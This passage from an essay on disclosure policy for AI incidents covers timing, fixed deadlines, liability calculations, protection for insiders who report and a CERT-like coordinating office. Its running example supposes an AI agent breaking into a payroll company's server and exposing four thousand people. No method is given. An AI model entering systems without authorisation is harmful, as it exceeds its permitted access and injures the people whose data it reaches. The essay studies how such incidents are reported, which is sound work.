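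Delaying disclosure helps only while someone is using the time to reduce the risk. The payroll company's software supplier needs weeks to write a repair, and the supplier's customers need more weeks to install it, so details of the method should wait. The fact that an agent entered the server can be published much sooner, once the company has closed the route or taken the server offline. Project Zero announces that a weakness exists long before describing it, and this practice could work for AI incidents if the first announcement leaves out the company's name. Naming a small company with an open server might reveal a good deal about where to look, whereas naming a widely used product reveals little.

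A fixed end date stops a temporary delay in disclosure from becoming permanent. AI makes that date harder to choose. Criminals can use AI to find flaws more easily, which is a reason to give vendors less time, but customers don't install repairs any faster as a result.

Liability could make developers pay for the harm their silence causes, but requiring only full compensation can still make silence cheaper than disclosure. Suppose the payroll break-in costs the four thousand people a total of €100,000 if they learn of it at once and €300,000 if they learn a month later. A developer that must compensate them in full pays €100,000 if it tells them immediately. If it stays silent and has a one in four chance of exposure, it pays €75,000 on average (a quarter of €300,000). If a court could triple the €200,000 that the delay added, silence would cost the developer €175,000 on average (a quarter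 of €700,000), which is more than it would pay if it told them at once. But courts would have to estimate how much harm the delay caused, which would be difficult when the logs are missing.

Liability works less well for leakers. An engineer who posts a dangerous method online could never pay for the damage, and the fear of a ruinous lawsuit would also deter her from harmless warnings. It would be better to make her legal protection depend on how carefully she acts. The law could protect an insider who tells the affected organisation or a suitable authority and leaves the method out of anything she publishes, but not someone who posts a complete set of logs before the weakness is fixed. This would do nothing about anonymous leakers, but it would give insiders who want to behave well a safe way to disclose.

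Many insiders would still not want to call the affected company themselves. The CERT Coordination Center already contacts vendors on behalf of people who find software vulnerabilities, and publishes on a known schedule. An equivalent office for AI incidents could call the payroll company on the day the engineer reported the break-in, without naming her. It could then publish the fact of the incident on a fixed date, even if the developer objected.

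Such an office would attract spies if it collected every developer's logs, but to warn victims it only needs to know who was affected, when, and whom to contact at the developer. The developer can then send the technical method directly to the payroll company, without the office holding it.
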